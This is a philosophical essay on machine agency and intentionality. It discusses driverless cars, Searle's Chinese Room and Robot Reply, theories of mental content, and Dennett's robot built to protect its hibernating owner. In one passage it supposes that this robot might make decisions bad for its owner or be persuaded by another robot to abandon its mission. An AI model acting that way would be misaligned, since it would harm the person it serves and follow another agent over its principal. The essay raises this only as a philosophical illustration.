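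Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with toys while its parents watch is acting on its own initiative, but a child who rakes leaves because a parent asked is helping with the parent's project. Nyholm thinks the car is always like the child raking leaves, so its driving is a collaboration with the traveller and the company. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that such machines have supervised agency but denies that using them is a way of acting together.

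Both views allow the car some agency. The comparison with the child supports this, since a child is still an agent when it picks up the rake. But the child might get bored and go back to its toys, whereas the car has no other goals.

### Does a fixed goal rule out agency?

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that present AI systems have even basic agency. They accept that a driverless car has "basic machine autonomy", which a remote-controlled car lacks. But they argue that AI systems work within the "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", so they only appear to pursue goals. They contrast such systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive.

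If the objection is that the car is rigid, the bacterium is a poor contrast. The bacterium can only vary how long it swims before it tumbles, and it swims toward some chemicals that are useless to it, whereas the car can wait, change lane or find another street. If the objection is that the bacterium's activity serves its own survival while the car's serves a passenger, the objection depends on the self-maintenance account, so the hunger striker is a problem for it too. In neither case does the difference between the car and the bacterium lie in somebody having set the objective beforehand.

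A mother looking for her lost child in a crowd did not choose to care about the child and could not stop caring if she tried. But she chooses where to look, whom to ask and when to call the police, and she is plainly an agent. So having a fixed final goal doesn't rule out agency if one can choose how to pursue it.

The car chooses its means freely in the sense that nobody selects them for it and it would choose differently in different traffic. It could not have chosen differently with the same software and inputs, unless randomness were involved. Philosophers have long disputed whether the mother could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances, but minimal agency does not depend on the answer.

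Formosa and colleagues have a stronger case about full autonomy. They compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because the systems cannot critically revise what others have imposed on them. They also cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. These comparisons give good reasons to deny that the car is fully autonomous, but they also suggest that a system can have basic agency without full autonomy. The man is still an agent when he decides to save the water, and so is a person who had an oppressive upbringing.

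Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* takes a position between these. Popa allows that a system can have minimal agency if it behaves as if it were following a goal. But Popa argues that the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system, and that any goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve theirs. Popa's main concern is that if we ignore the human goals, we will misjudge who is responsible for what the system does.

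Popa adopts Barandiaran and colleagues' notion of minimal agency, but has to loosen their normativity condition so that a system can be an agent by pursuing somebody else's goal. Without this change, the car would not qualify as an agent, just as the thermostat does not.

Suppose the passenger dies on the way and nobody at the company knows. The car finds a street closed and goes around it, although no living person now wants it to reach the station. Human goals explain why the car exists and why it set out, but we need only its stored destination and its information about the streets to explain why it turned left at the barrier. Popa could reply that the car is still doing what people designed it to do. That is true, but it makes human goals part of the car's history, and we can describe what the car is pursuing now without them.

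The car also differs from the mother in that the next passenger can replace the station with the airport, and the car will head there just as readily. If a stranger could change what the mother was looking for by typing in a new name, we would doubt that the search was really hers. This is a better reason to deny that the station is the car's own goal than how fixed the goal is, but the car may still be pursuing the station.

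### A car with reversed steering

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. This test doesn't depend on who owns the goal.

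The paper's main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, its chance would be 0.3 if it chose right and 0.7 if it chose left. A mouse that learned this and switched to left would pass the test.

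Suppose a mechanic connects the car's steering backwards, so that a command to turn left turns it right. If each correction normally halves the car's distance from the centre of the lane, each one now increases that distance by half, and an error of 10 centimetres grows to 15, then 22.5, then nearly 34.

A car with fixed software fails the test because it keeps making the wrong correction until it leaves the lane or a safety system stops it. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools the room. They also say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent after training, because it no longer adapts.

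A car that relearns compares its commands with the movements that follow, detects that they are opposite, and reverses its commands. It passes the test without help, as a human driver probably would after a few seconds.

If engineers have to retrain the car, the car alone still fails, but the larger system that includes the training process and the engineers passes. Waymo's cars improve in a similar way. The Critic flags poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives, tests them in simulation and releases the new software only after a safety review. Kenton and colleagues welcome the conclusion that the larger system passes, arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But engineers would pass the test without a car, so including them makes the result less informative. An automated training process could also learn to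 steer the other way if somebody put the reversed steering into the simulation.

The test is awkward for anyone who thinks a feedback loop is enough to make a system an agent. The torpedo fails because, if its rudder worked backwards, it would turn away from the ship and never correct the mistake. A bacterium whose motors responded the wrong way would probably swim away from food until it starved, though natural selection might correct the fault over many generations. The test treats evolution and engineering alike, which fits the reply that our goals came from outside us too. But it counts the torpedo and the bacterium as agents only together with the processes that made them.

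Relearning is also harder to separate from fixed software than these cases suggest. A recurrent network could be trained on cars with normal steering and cars with reversed steering. At the start of each trip, it would turn the wheel slightly, detect which way the car moves, and store the result in its hidden state. It would handle the reversal as well as the car that relearns, yet its software would never change. We could say that it adopts a new policy, or that it has always had one policy, which begins with a test of the steering.

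The closed street raises the same problem. Turning right used to lead to the station and now leads to a barrier, so the car takes another route. If we treat the closure as a change in what turning right does, the car passes the test for its choice of route but not for its steering. It fails for both if we treat the closure as one more input to an unchanged rule.

### Agency and the choice of frame

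Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the agents their method finds depend on which variables are chosen. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by Abel and colleagues, argues that agency in general depends on such choices, because applying each of its four conditions requires a prior decision, such as which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues call the set of these decisions a reference frame, and argue that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

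The choice of goal shows why Abel and colleagues think a frame is necessary. We can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude these cases, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's idea that we should ascribe goals when doing so is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might also help us choose between frames, but leave that for future work.

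Agency is still a matter of fact under their argument. The passenger is at rest relative to the car and moving relative to the street, and both are facts. Similarly, once we decide to consider this vehicle, on this trip, with its current software, it is a fact that it will go around a closed street and won't learn to cope with reversed steering. Which frame to use often depends on why we are asking. A pedestrian who wants to know whether the car will stop should consider the vehicle as it is. An investigator who wants to know why the company's cars keep making the same mistake should include the training process and the engineers.

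Barandiaran and colleagues would object that some boundaries aren't arbitrary, because a bacterium makes its own membrane. The car makes no such boundary, so we could define the system as the driving network alone, the whole vehicle, or the vehicle and the computers that retrain it, and the car's own activity doesn't favour any of these. That makes it harder to say which system is the agent, but each one includes something that uses feedback to steer toward the station.

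## Searle's robot with a rule-follower inside

Waymo's car keeps a list of the objects around it, and one entry matches the cyclist ahead. Engineers who inspect the list take that entry to be about her. The philosopher John Searle argued that no program could give a machine intentionality, meaning states that are about things such as the cyclist, even if the machine had cameras and limbs. If he was right, a program-controlled perception-action loop isn't enough for intentional agency, which requires intentionality.

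Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) argues against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything the computer does but understands none of the Chinese, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his view, the program's symbols are about hamburgers only for the people who write the program and read the answers. Philosophers say a state has derived intentionality if it has its content only because someone uses or interprets it that way. A state with original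 intentionality has its content in its own right, as a person's belief about hamburgers seems to.

### The Robot Reply

In the Robot Reply, researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see and arms and legs to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains the appeal of this idea by noting that most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or eaten one, and a robot might learn what the word means in a similar way. The reply is close to the argument from the loop, but its conclusion is about meaning rather than agency.

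Searle answered that people who make this reply already concede his main point, since they add causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back work the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

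We can set out his answer as an argument:

- **A.** A person could do everything the robot's computer does by following rules about the shapes of symbols.
- **B.** Following the rules would not give the person any thoughts about the street outside.
- **C.** If the person has no such thoughts, neither does the robot, or the person and robot together.
- **D.** So a program, cameras and limbs are not enough to give a robot intentionality.

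Premise A is true only of a very fast person. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (in *Consciousness*, 2005) notes that a pair of colour cameras produces over 440 megabits of data per second. Someone who read one bit per second would need about 14 years to read one second of video, so they couldn't react to the cyclist in time. Searle could stipulate a faster person, because his point is about what is possible in principle. But the example is persuasive partly because we picture a clerk in a quiet room rather than a process fast enough to steer through traffic.

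The person might also guess that he was steering something if the incoming symbols always changed in the same way after he handed out a certain symbol. But he would have learned this by using his own intelligence, not by following the rules, so premise B still holds.

Premise C is the weak one, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Searle understood English, though none of his neurons did. The person inside the robot does the job of the computer's processor, and few people who think a robot could understand anything think its processor would do the understanding.

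### Could the whole robot understand?

Searle answered the suggestion that the whole system understands by imagining that he memorised the rules, did all the work in his head and left the room. Every part of the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The philosopher David Cole replied that there might be two minds in one head. If people asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't describe Searle or reflect his beliefs. So if anyone understood the questions, it would be someone other than Searle, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese wouldn't show that nobody understood them. This is a good objection to premise C, but it doesn't show that there is a second mind. Searle complained that people had no reason to believe in one unless they already assumed that the right inputs, outputs and program were enough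 for a mind.

Searle's reply that he could memorise the rules works less well against the robot, because he can't memorise a camera or legs. If he climbs out and uses his own eyes, he will see the cyclist but will no longer be running the robot. If he stays connected to the robot's camera, part of the system remains outside him.

Suppose the person hands over a symbol and the robot's arm goes up. On Davidson's account of action, the person has raised the arm without knowing it, just as the man who turned on the light alerted the prowler. But the person handed over the symbol to follow the rules, which doesn't explain why the arm should go up at this moment, when a cyclist is waiting for a signal. Searle would say that the only explanation is mechanical. Someone who credits the whole robot with beliefs would say that it was waving the cyclist on. The person's ignorance doesn't settle which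 of them is right.

### The right connections to the world

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that a program is not enough for beliefs and desires, but he thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. He argued that connections passing through a man in the robot's head are not the right ones. Davidson's climber is similar, because his desire caused his grip to loosen, but in the wrong way. Fodor was right that one bad kind of connection doesn't show that every kind is bad. But he admitted that we don't know what the right connections are. We would also need to know why a man who passes on every signal correctly spoils a connection that a chip would preserve.

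The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the claim that the whole room understands, but has also endorsed a version of the Robot Reply. He calls the problem of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. If we looked up a word in a dictionary written entirely in a language we didn't know, its definition would only lead us to more words we didn't know. Harnad proposes grounding some symbols in the ability to sense, sort and handle the things they stand for. On this view, sensing and acting are necessary for meaning, but they may not be enough, because Harnad appears to follow Searle in linking understanding to consciousness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

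Kuipers describes the connection in more detail. He adds to Searle's room a torrent of sensory data that enters through one wall and leaves through another. The room can't store it all, so it needs pointers to the parts that matter, which he calls trackers. A tracker takes in *z*(*t*), everything the sensors deliver at time *t*, and produces *m*(*t*), a symbolic description of one object.

Suppose a tracker is following the cyclist. It uses feedback to keep its pointers on her image as she moves. If a van hides her, it predicts where she will reappear and tries to find her again. If another part of the system needs the colour of her jacket, the tracker supplies a fresh sample from the camera. Kuipers argues that this tracking gives the system's symbol for the cyclist its intentionality, because a causal chain runs from her through the sensors to the symbol.

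He expected Searle to call this derived intentionality, because a programmer wrote the tracker. He replied that a robot could learn its trackers from signals nobody had interpreted for it, and would then have intentionality of its own. His evidence was preliminary. In 1997 he and David Pierce had shown that a robot could learn rules for controlling its movements in this way, and he assumed similar methods would extend to tracking objects. The blind navigators of 2023 give his idea some further support, because they learned to keep a usable map in their hidden state although nobody had designed one. But people had chosen their reward and given them their position in labelled coordinates.

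Even if a robot learned everything from raw signals, we would still have to say what its symbols were about. A tracker can follow a plastic bag as well as it follows a cyclist. Kuipers's account helps explain which object a symbol is connected to, but not what would make it wrong to apply the symbol "pedestrian" to that object.

### The plastic bag

A plastic bag drifts across the road, the car's classifier labels it "pedestrian", and the car brakes. What makes this a mistake rather than a correct detection of "pedestrian or bag"?

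An account of content needs to explain how a state can be wrong, because a state that could never be wrong would hardly represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) begins with a crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat, the theory implies that her belief means "cat or small fox", because a fox caused it, and so Joan is right. Every possible error becomes part of the content in this way, which Fodor called the disjunction problem.

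Feedback doesn't determine what counts as a correct label. A car that has labelled a bag "pedestrian" keeps its distance just as it would from a person, and drives on when the bag has blown away. If the label changes to "bag" as the car gets closer, the car has not necessarily corrected a mistake. The earlier label might have meant "pedestrian or distant bag", in which case neither label was wrong.

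### What designers and annotators meant

One answer is that the engineers intended the label to pick out pedestrians. Searle would accept this for the car. He thought we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. Labelling the bag a pedestrian is then a mistake by the engineers' standard, but the label's content is derived from their intentions.

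Suppose another company buys the same classifier to count anything that moves across a car park, and keeps the old label. The bag sets off the same internal state as before, and the company is satisfied. If the content of the state depends on what people want from the classifier, the state is now correct, although nothing in the machine has changed. That seems reasonable for a word on a screen, but it is less helpful if we want to know what the state does inside a car that no one is watching.

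Classifiers commonly learn from images that people have labelled, and engineers measure errors by comparing the output with such labels. But the labels can't be the final standard for what counts as an error, because they depend on what people understood and intended. If none of the training images showed a drifting bag, the labels fit "pedestrian" and "pedestrian or bag" equally well. To rule out the second, we have to ask what the annotators would have said about a bag, and that depends on what they meant by "pedestrian". Annotators also make mistakes. If a tired one had labelled fifty bags as pedestrians, we would want to correct the labels.

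### Selected functions

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain error in terms of selected functions, without relying on anyone's intentions. Natural selection kept hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function, and a damaged heart still has that function when it can't perform it. If a brain state has the function of carrying information about something, it can fail in a similar way.

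Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He considered ocean bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them point toward magnetic north, which guides them down to sediment with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead them up into water that kills them. The magnets then seem to misrepresent where there is little oxygen, if indicating that is their function, but they are accurate if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

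Dretske responded in 1986 by requiring that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, with no fixed limit. By this standard, a car with fixed software may represent only a long list of patterns in its sensors. A car that kept learning new signs of pedestrians would more plausibly represent pedestrians themselves. But the requirement would also rule out innate perception, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general condition.

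Millikan puts more weight on how a system uses its signals. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy when there wasn't. So the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. In the car, the classifier sends the signal and the planner responds to it. Suppose training kept the planner braking at "pedestrian" because this prevented collisions with people, while braking for bags only delayed the car. Then labeling a bag "pedestrian" is a mistake, like a splash when there is no danger.

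This accounts for the mistake better than the designer's intention does, because it explains what the state contributes to the car's driving. It can also apply beyond biological evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Millikan and others accept that learning can give states their functions, and that the philosopher Justin Garson would count any process that keeps some variants and drops others, even if none of them reproduce. Training a network could plausibly count as such a process.

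The account is less successful at specifying exactly what the label means. A frog snaps at flies, but Bergman points out that an air-gun pellet can also set off the state that triggers its tongue. The frog has made a mistake if that state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Millikan's theory supports "food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors by getting them food.

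The philosopher Paul Pietroski argued that usefulness can give the wrong answer about what a state represents. He imagined creatures called kimu, some of which come to detect red and enjoy it. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, and they survive because their predators hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in them is about being away from predators, although it seems to be about red. By the same reasoning, the car's label might mean "thing that incurs a penalty when hit". Applying the label to a bag would still be a mistake, provided that hitting bags incurred no penalty, but the label would no longer mean quite what "pedestrian" means.

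Selected functions also make content depend on the past. Godfrey-Smith (1998) says in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that theories based on them are controversial because an organism's history affects what its present thoughts are about. If an exact duplicate of the car came together by accident, it would have the same loop but no selected functions, and the same problem comes up again with the evolved robot. The real car has a further problem, because people chose what its training would reward. A function that depends on somebody's intentions can't explain original intentionality, since it takes intentionality for granted. Dennett's robot raises the separate question of whether evolution makes our own content derived too.

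### The intentional stance

Dennett asks which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of everything a system does. Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) discusses a laptop that "wants" to print a document and "discovers" that the printer is out of paper. On Dennett's view, we can mean such words literally.

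Suppose that after labelling the bag "pedestrian", the car predicts that the bag will cross at walking speed, leaves room for it on the far kerb, and waits for it to finish crossing. This behaviour makes sense if the car believes the bag is a person. If the car believed only that the thing was a pedestrian or a bag, we would expect it to allow for a gust of wind. The best interpretation is therefore that the car has a false belief. The torpedo, by contrast, does too little for us to choose between "pursues loud noises" and "evens out the loudness at its two microphones", and Dennett would say that there may be no further fact about which description is correct.

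Searle objected that the difference between minds and other things can't depend on the observer, or we could treat hurricanes as minds if we liked. But we can't choose which interpretations predict well, and "the hurricane wants to reach Florida" predicts less well than an ordinary weather forecast. A harder objection to answer is that physics could in principle predict the car's behavior as well, without mentioning beliefs. The usual reply is that a purely physical description would leave out a pattern that many differently built cars share, which is close to Fulda's reason for ascribing goals to cheetahs and amoebas.

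Searle accepted that if a robot behaved just like a human being, we would be unable to resist ascribing intentionality to it. But he thought that once we found a man inside matching symbols, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". On Dennett's intentional stance, the discovery needn't change anything, because "it has seen the cyclist" is still far more useful for predicting whether the robot will stop than anything we know about the man.

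The philosopher Christian List takes a more realist position, which Gudmunsen also discusses. For List, successful interpretation is evidence that a system is an agent, but the system is an agent because it has internal states that play the right roles. On this view, we would have to examine the man's notes and rules to see whether some of them play the role of beliefs. If he does everything the computer did, they play that role as well as the computer's states did.

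### What this means for the loop

The four answers differ on whether the loop settles what the car's label is about.

| What fixes the content | Could two cars with the same loop differ in content? | Is the content the car's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Yes, if their designers had different aims | No |
| Training labels | Yes, if their annotators would have disagreed about cases that never came up | No |
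| Selected function | Yes, if training kept the same state for different reasons | Disputed, because people set up the training |
| Best interpretation | No, if the cars would behave alike in every situation | Yes, in the only sense that Dennett recognises |

The loop can be sufficient only under the intentional stance, and only if it is rich enough to favour one interpretation. Action matters in Millikan's theory too, since a label that nothing in the car ever used would have no content. But the theory also requires a history that premises 1 to 3 don't mention.

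So if the argument from the loop is meant to establish intentional agency, premise 4 needs either a particular history or something like Dennett's view of belief. Searle's example is a much weaker objection to minimal agency. If the person inside worked fast enough, the robot would still steer around the cyclist and return to its route after a push, because the person's ignorance wouldn't interrupt the feedback.

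### Intending and consciousness

Because intentionality is wider than intending to act, the car's label could really be about a pedestrian without the car intending to stop.

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, which is distinct from consciousness, but by 2010 he was presenting it as showing that a program is not enough for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. In his later work, Searle held that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least the kind of state that could become conscious. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France meets this condition because they could wake up and think about it, but a label in an unconscious car does not, however well the car tracks pedestrians.

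Neither selected-function theories nor the intentional stance requires consciousness for content. Gudmunsen cites several philosophers who think the standard accounts of belief and desire don't require feeling. Kuipers uses trackers to explain both consciousness and intentionality, but someone could accept his account of how a symbol refers to a cyclist and reject his claim that the robot would be conscious. Other philosophers hold that content comes from conscious experience, and they would agree with Searle on this point.

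Searle thought that brains produce intentionality through their particular causal powers, as plants carry out photosynthesis. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. The comparison works better against a program in a room than against a robot, because a robot that steers around a cyclist is really steering, not simulating it. He could reply that steering is different from understanding. But he never specified which causal powers matter, so his view gives us no way to test a machine built from other materials.

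However, Searle thought a machine could have thoughts of its own even if someone had made it. He said that a man-made machine could obviously think if it were enough like us inside: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." His objection to the robot is about what goes on inside it, so it would apply equally to an undesigned robot with the same program.

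## Dennett's robot built to protect its sleeping owner

Searle objected to what goes on inside a robot, but other people object to its having a maker. In *Language, Understanding, and the Gap Between Designed and Evolved Minds*, the blogger jerlich considers design a deeper gap between AI systems and humans than any lack of understanding, but ends with a doubt, because genes, environment and the laws of physics strongly shape us too. Dennett had used a similar idea earlier, in an essay published in 1987, where he described a robot that somebody builds for a purpose and argued that evolution made us in much the same way.

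### Four centuries asleep

You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about 400 years. Your children and grandchildren will die long before you wake, and you can't count on later descendants to care about you.

You could put the capsule in a building with a good supply of water and sunlight, but the building couldn't move if somebody decided to run a motorway through it. Dennett compares this to the way plants live. The alternative is to build a giant robot that can move, as animals do, and put the capsule inside it.

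You can't steer while you are asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy and anticipate and avoid danger. Other people may have built similar robots, so yours may have to compete for fuel and water, and work out when an alliance is worth the risk. It will set subsidiary goals, some of which could take a century to achieve. It will also monitor its own states and be able to talk about them. Some of its decisions may be bad for you, and Dennett allows that another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

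His argument from this robot has four steps:

- Suppose that an artefact can have only derived intentionality, because its content and goals come from its maker's purposes. The robot looks for fuel only because you wanted to wake up in 2401, so it doesn't really plan or decide anything.
- Natural selection shaped our bodies and minds in ways that preserved our genes, much as you shaped the robot to preserve you. Dennett takes this picture from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who called organisms "survival machines".
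- So if the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, ours is derived too.
- If ours is real all the same, then the robot's can also be real.

Dennett accepts that our intentionality is both derived and real. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) quotes him as writing that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. Anyone who finds this absurd can reject the argument's first step and deny that the robot's origin settles whether its intentionality is derived. But they can't count the robot's origin against it and ignore our own unless they can identify a relevant difference between engineering and natural selection.

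One difference is that you both design the robot and benefit from it, while no single thing plays both roles for us. Our genes benefit, but Dennett says they are too stupid to design anything and gives the role of designer to natural selection.

### The vending machine that moved to Panama

Dennett leads up to the robot with a simpler example, a coin-testing device in a US drinks machine. When the device accepts a coin, it enters a state that Dennett calls Q, which means roughly "this is a US quarter". If a worthless metal disc of the right weight and size triggers Q, we say that the device has made a mistake, but only because its owners want quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters and good fakes.

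Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued quarter-balboa coins that standard vending machines couldn't distinguish from US quarters. Suppose a drinks company in Panama chooses one of these machines because it accepts quarter-balboas. The machine works exactly as before, but accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake.

| Object that sets off the state | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
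| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Metal disc | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett thinks the change in what the machine's state means depends on why the machine is there. If the company selected it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is already correct. If it reached Panama by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and the state gets its new meaning only when somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

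Few philosophers would object to this account of a vending machine, but Dennett also applies it to people. Suppose a man called Jones is secretly moved to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. He looks out of the window and has a thought that he would express by saying "There's a horse." Searle and Fodor would say that there is a fact about whether Jones has a false belief about horses or a true belief about the lookalikes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett says that we can only ask which interpretation makes better sense of Jones, and that if two do equally well, there is no further fact about what he believes.

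The hibernation robot supports the comparison with humans better than the vending machine does, which is only weak evidence about Jones. If a biologist explained how the animal differed from a horse, Jones could say that he had taken it for one, and he would describe the next one differently. The vending machine's coin tester cannot treat any of its own acceptances as a mistake. The robot is more like Jones because it can report what it took something to be. Dennett thinks these reports would probably be the best evidence we could easily get about what the robot's states mean.

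### Can our content come from nobody?

A philosopher who sides with Searle and Fodor can object that our thoughts can't derive their content from natural selection or genes, because neither has intentions. A shopping list, by contrast, gets its meaning from what the shopper means by it.

Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks it can favour a design for one reason rather than another. Hearts, for example, spread because they pumped blood, not because of the rhythm they made. He adds that if all meaning came from earlier meaning, the chain would go back forever, so meaning must have started with something that doesn't represent anything.

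This is a plausible account of how meaning could have begun, but it gives little reason to call the content of our thoughts derived. Derived content, in the usual sense, depends on a user or an interpreter, and natural selection is neither. Our content is derived only in the looser sense that an outside process explains how we came to have it, which doesn't imply that it really belongs to somebody else.

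On Millikan's theory, natural selection can give a state content of its own without a designer. Dretske puts more weight on learning. He told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was first made, but could acquire it later. On his view, the robot's states have only derived content on the day you fall asleep. After the robot has spent a few years learning to find fuel and avoid floods, some of them may have content of their own.

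Fodor asked how we could tell when the learning period ends and mistakes become possible. Dennett agreed that any line would be arbitrary. He also argued that if learning can give content to an animal's states, natural selection should be able to do the same for a species over many generations. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, though it has never learned what this achieves. These are good objections to making learning a requirement, but they don't undermine Dretske's concession that a machine with a maker could come to have original content.

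### Does selection explain us as a programmer explains a program?

Nanay thinks Dennett's comparison fails for a different reason. A programmer's work is enough to explain what a program is supposed to do. For the comparison to hold, natural selection must also be enough to explain what our minds are supposed to do, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it is.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that selection only removes organisms and doesn't create their traits. Suppose a mutation gives one of two sisters sharper eyes. The other sister dies young, and the survivor has a daughter who inherits the sharp eyes. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has sharp eyes, and she would have had them even if her aunt had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay doesn't try to settle this dispute,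 but points out that Dennett has to assume a controversial answer to it.

Nanay's other reason concerns what makes two things the same kind of thing. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because its maker designed corkscrews of that kind to open them. But selection acted on my ancestors' hearts, not on mine, so we need a reason to count mine as the same kind of thing. We can't appeal to its function, because that is what we are trying to explain, or to its shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. If we appeal to descent, we have to put an eagle's wing in the same category as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. Nanay concludes that computers have derived intentionality in a sense in which we don't, but stresses that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

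The problem about kinds seems to prove too much. If it counts against what Dennett says about minds, it also counts against saying that hearts are for pumping because selection favoured pumping. The contrast with machines also depends on the maker's work being enough to fix what the machine's states are for. This is plausible for a corkscrew, but less so for a robot that is 300 years into its journey and tracking a rival its designer never heard of.

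### Acting of its own accord

Some philosophers think that a design specification completely determines an artefact's purpose and function, so the artefact could never act of its own accord. On this view, whatever the robot did would be an extension of your agency. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines this view through an argument the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981.

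Baker argued that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming an intention means thinking something like "I shall do this" and endorsing it. No description can replace the "I" in that thought. Oedipus, for example, could demand that somebody find the killer of King Laius without realising that he was the killer. Baker concluded that machines can't act because, in her view, they only transform input according to rules, and no amount of information about oneself from the outside can add up to a first-person point of view.

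Berkich replies that Baker asks too much even of people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs the nearest tree, and he might be killed if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". Davidson's account of acting for a reason requires a suitable desire and belief, but doesn't explicitly mention a first-person perspective. The caveman's belief has to be about the individual who is in fact himself, but Berkich thinks he doesn't need to reflect that it is. Baker later accepted that a dog with no concept of itself can reason from its own point of view about where it buried a bone.

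Berkich also thinks that Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. He compares programming, as Baker understood it, to cutting notches into the edge of a plastic disc that steers a toy car. Whoever cuts the notches decides every turn. But we could give the car an echo-locator and a disc that notches itself when the car meets an obstacle. We could also give the car a navigation goal and let it recut the disc according to whether it was getting closer to that goal. Or it could start with many discs, throw out those that got it stuck, and copy the others with changes. In these cases the car uses information that its programmer never had.

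His real-world example is the pair of Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes and chose among them. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention-formation, and admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

The hibernation robot is a good answer to the claim that a machine can do only what its specification already contains, because it might cross a mountain range that wasn't on any map you gave it. But the toy car and the rovers, like the driverless taxi, find their own way only to places that somebody else picked.

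### What a system is for and what it pursues

A system's design objective is what its makers, or the process that produced it, shaped it to do well. The system itself may pursue a different goal, or none. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of insects, whose instincts let them contribute to complex societies that no individual insect understands or is trying to maintain.

Ngo suggests that a system has goals of its own to the extent that it has six traits. It understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers many possible plans, including long ones, and chooses among them by their outcomes. It takes distant effects into account, acts as a unified whole, and changes its plans when circumstances change. Each trait is a matter of degree, and a satellite navigation program has a little of one or two, while Dennett's robot would have a good deal of all six. None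 of the six concerns where a goal came from, so on this account, protecting you could be the robot's own goal because you succeeded in giving it that goal.

Humans are the usual example of a gap between what a system was built or selected for and what it pursues. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more surviving descendants, yet many people use contraception. They want sex, love or a career, and they act on those desires even when this means having fewer children. Hardly anyone would say that these desires belong to their genes.

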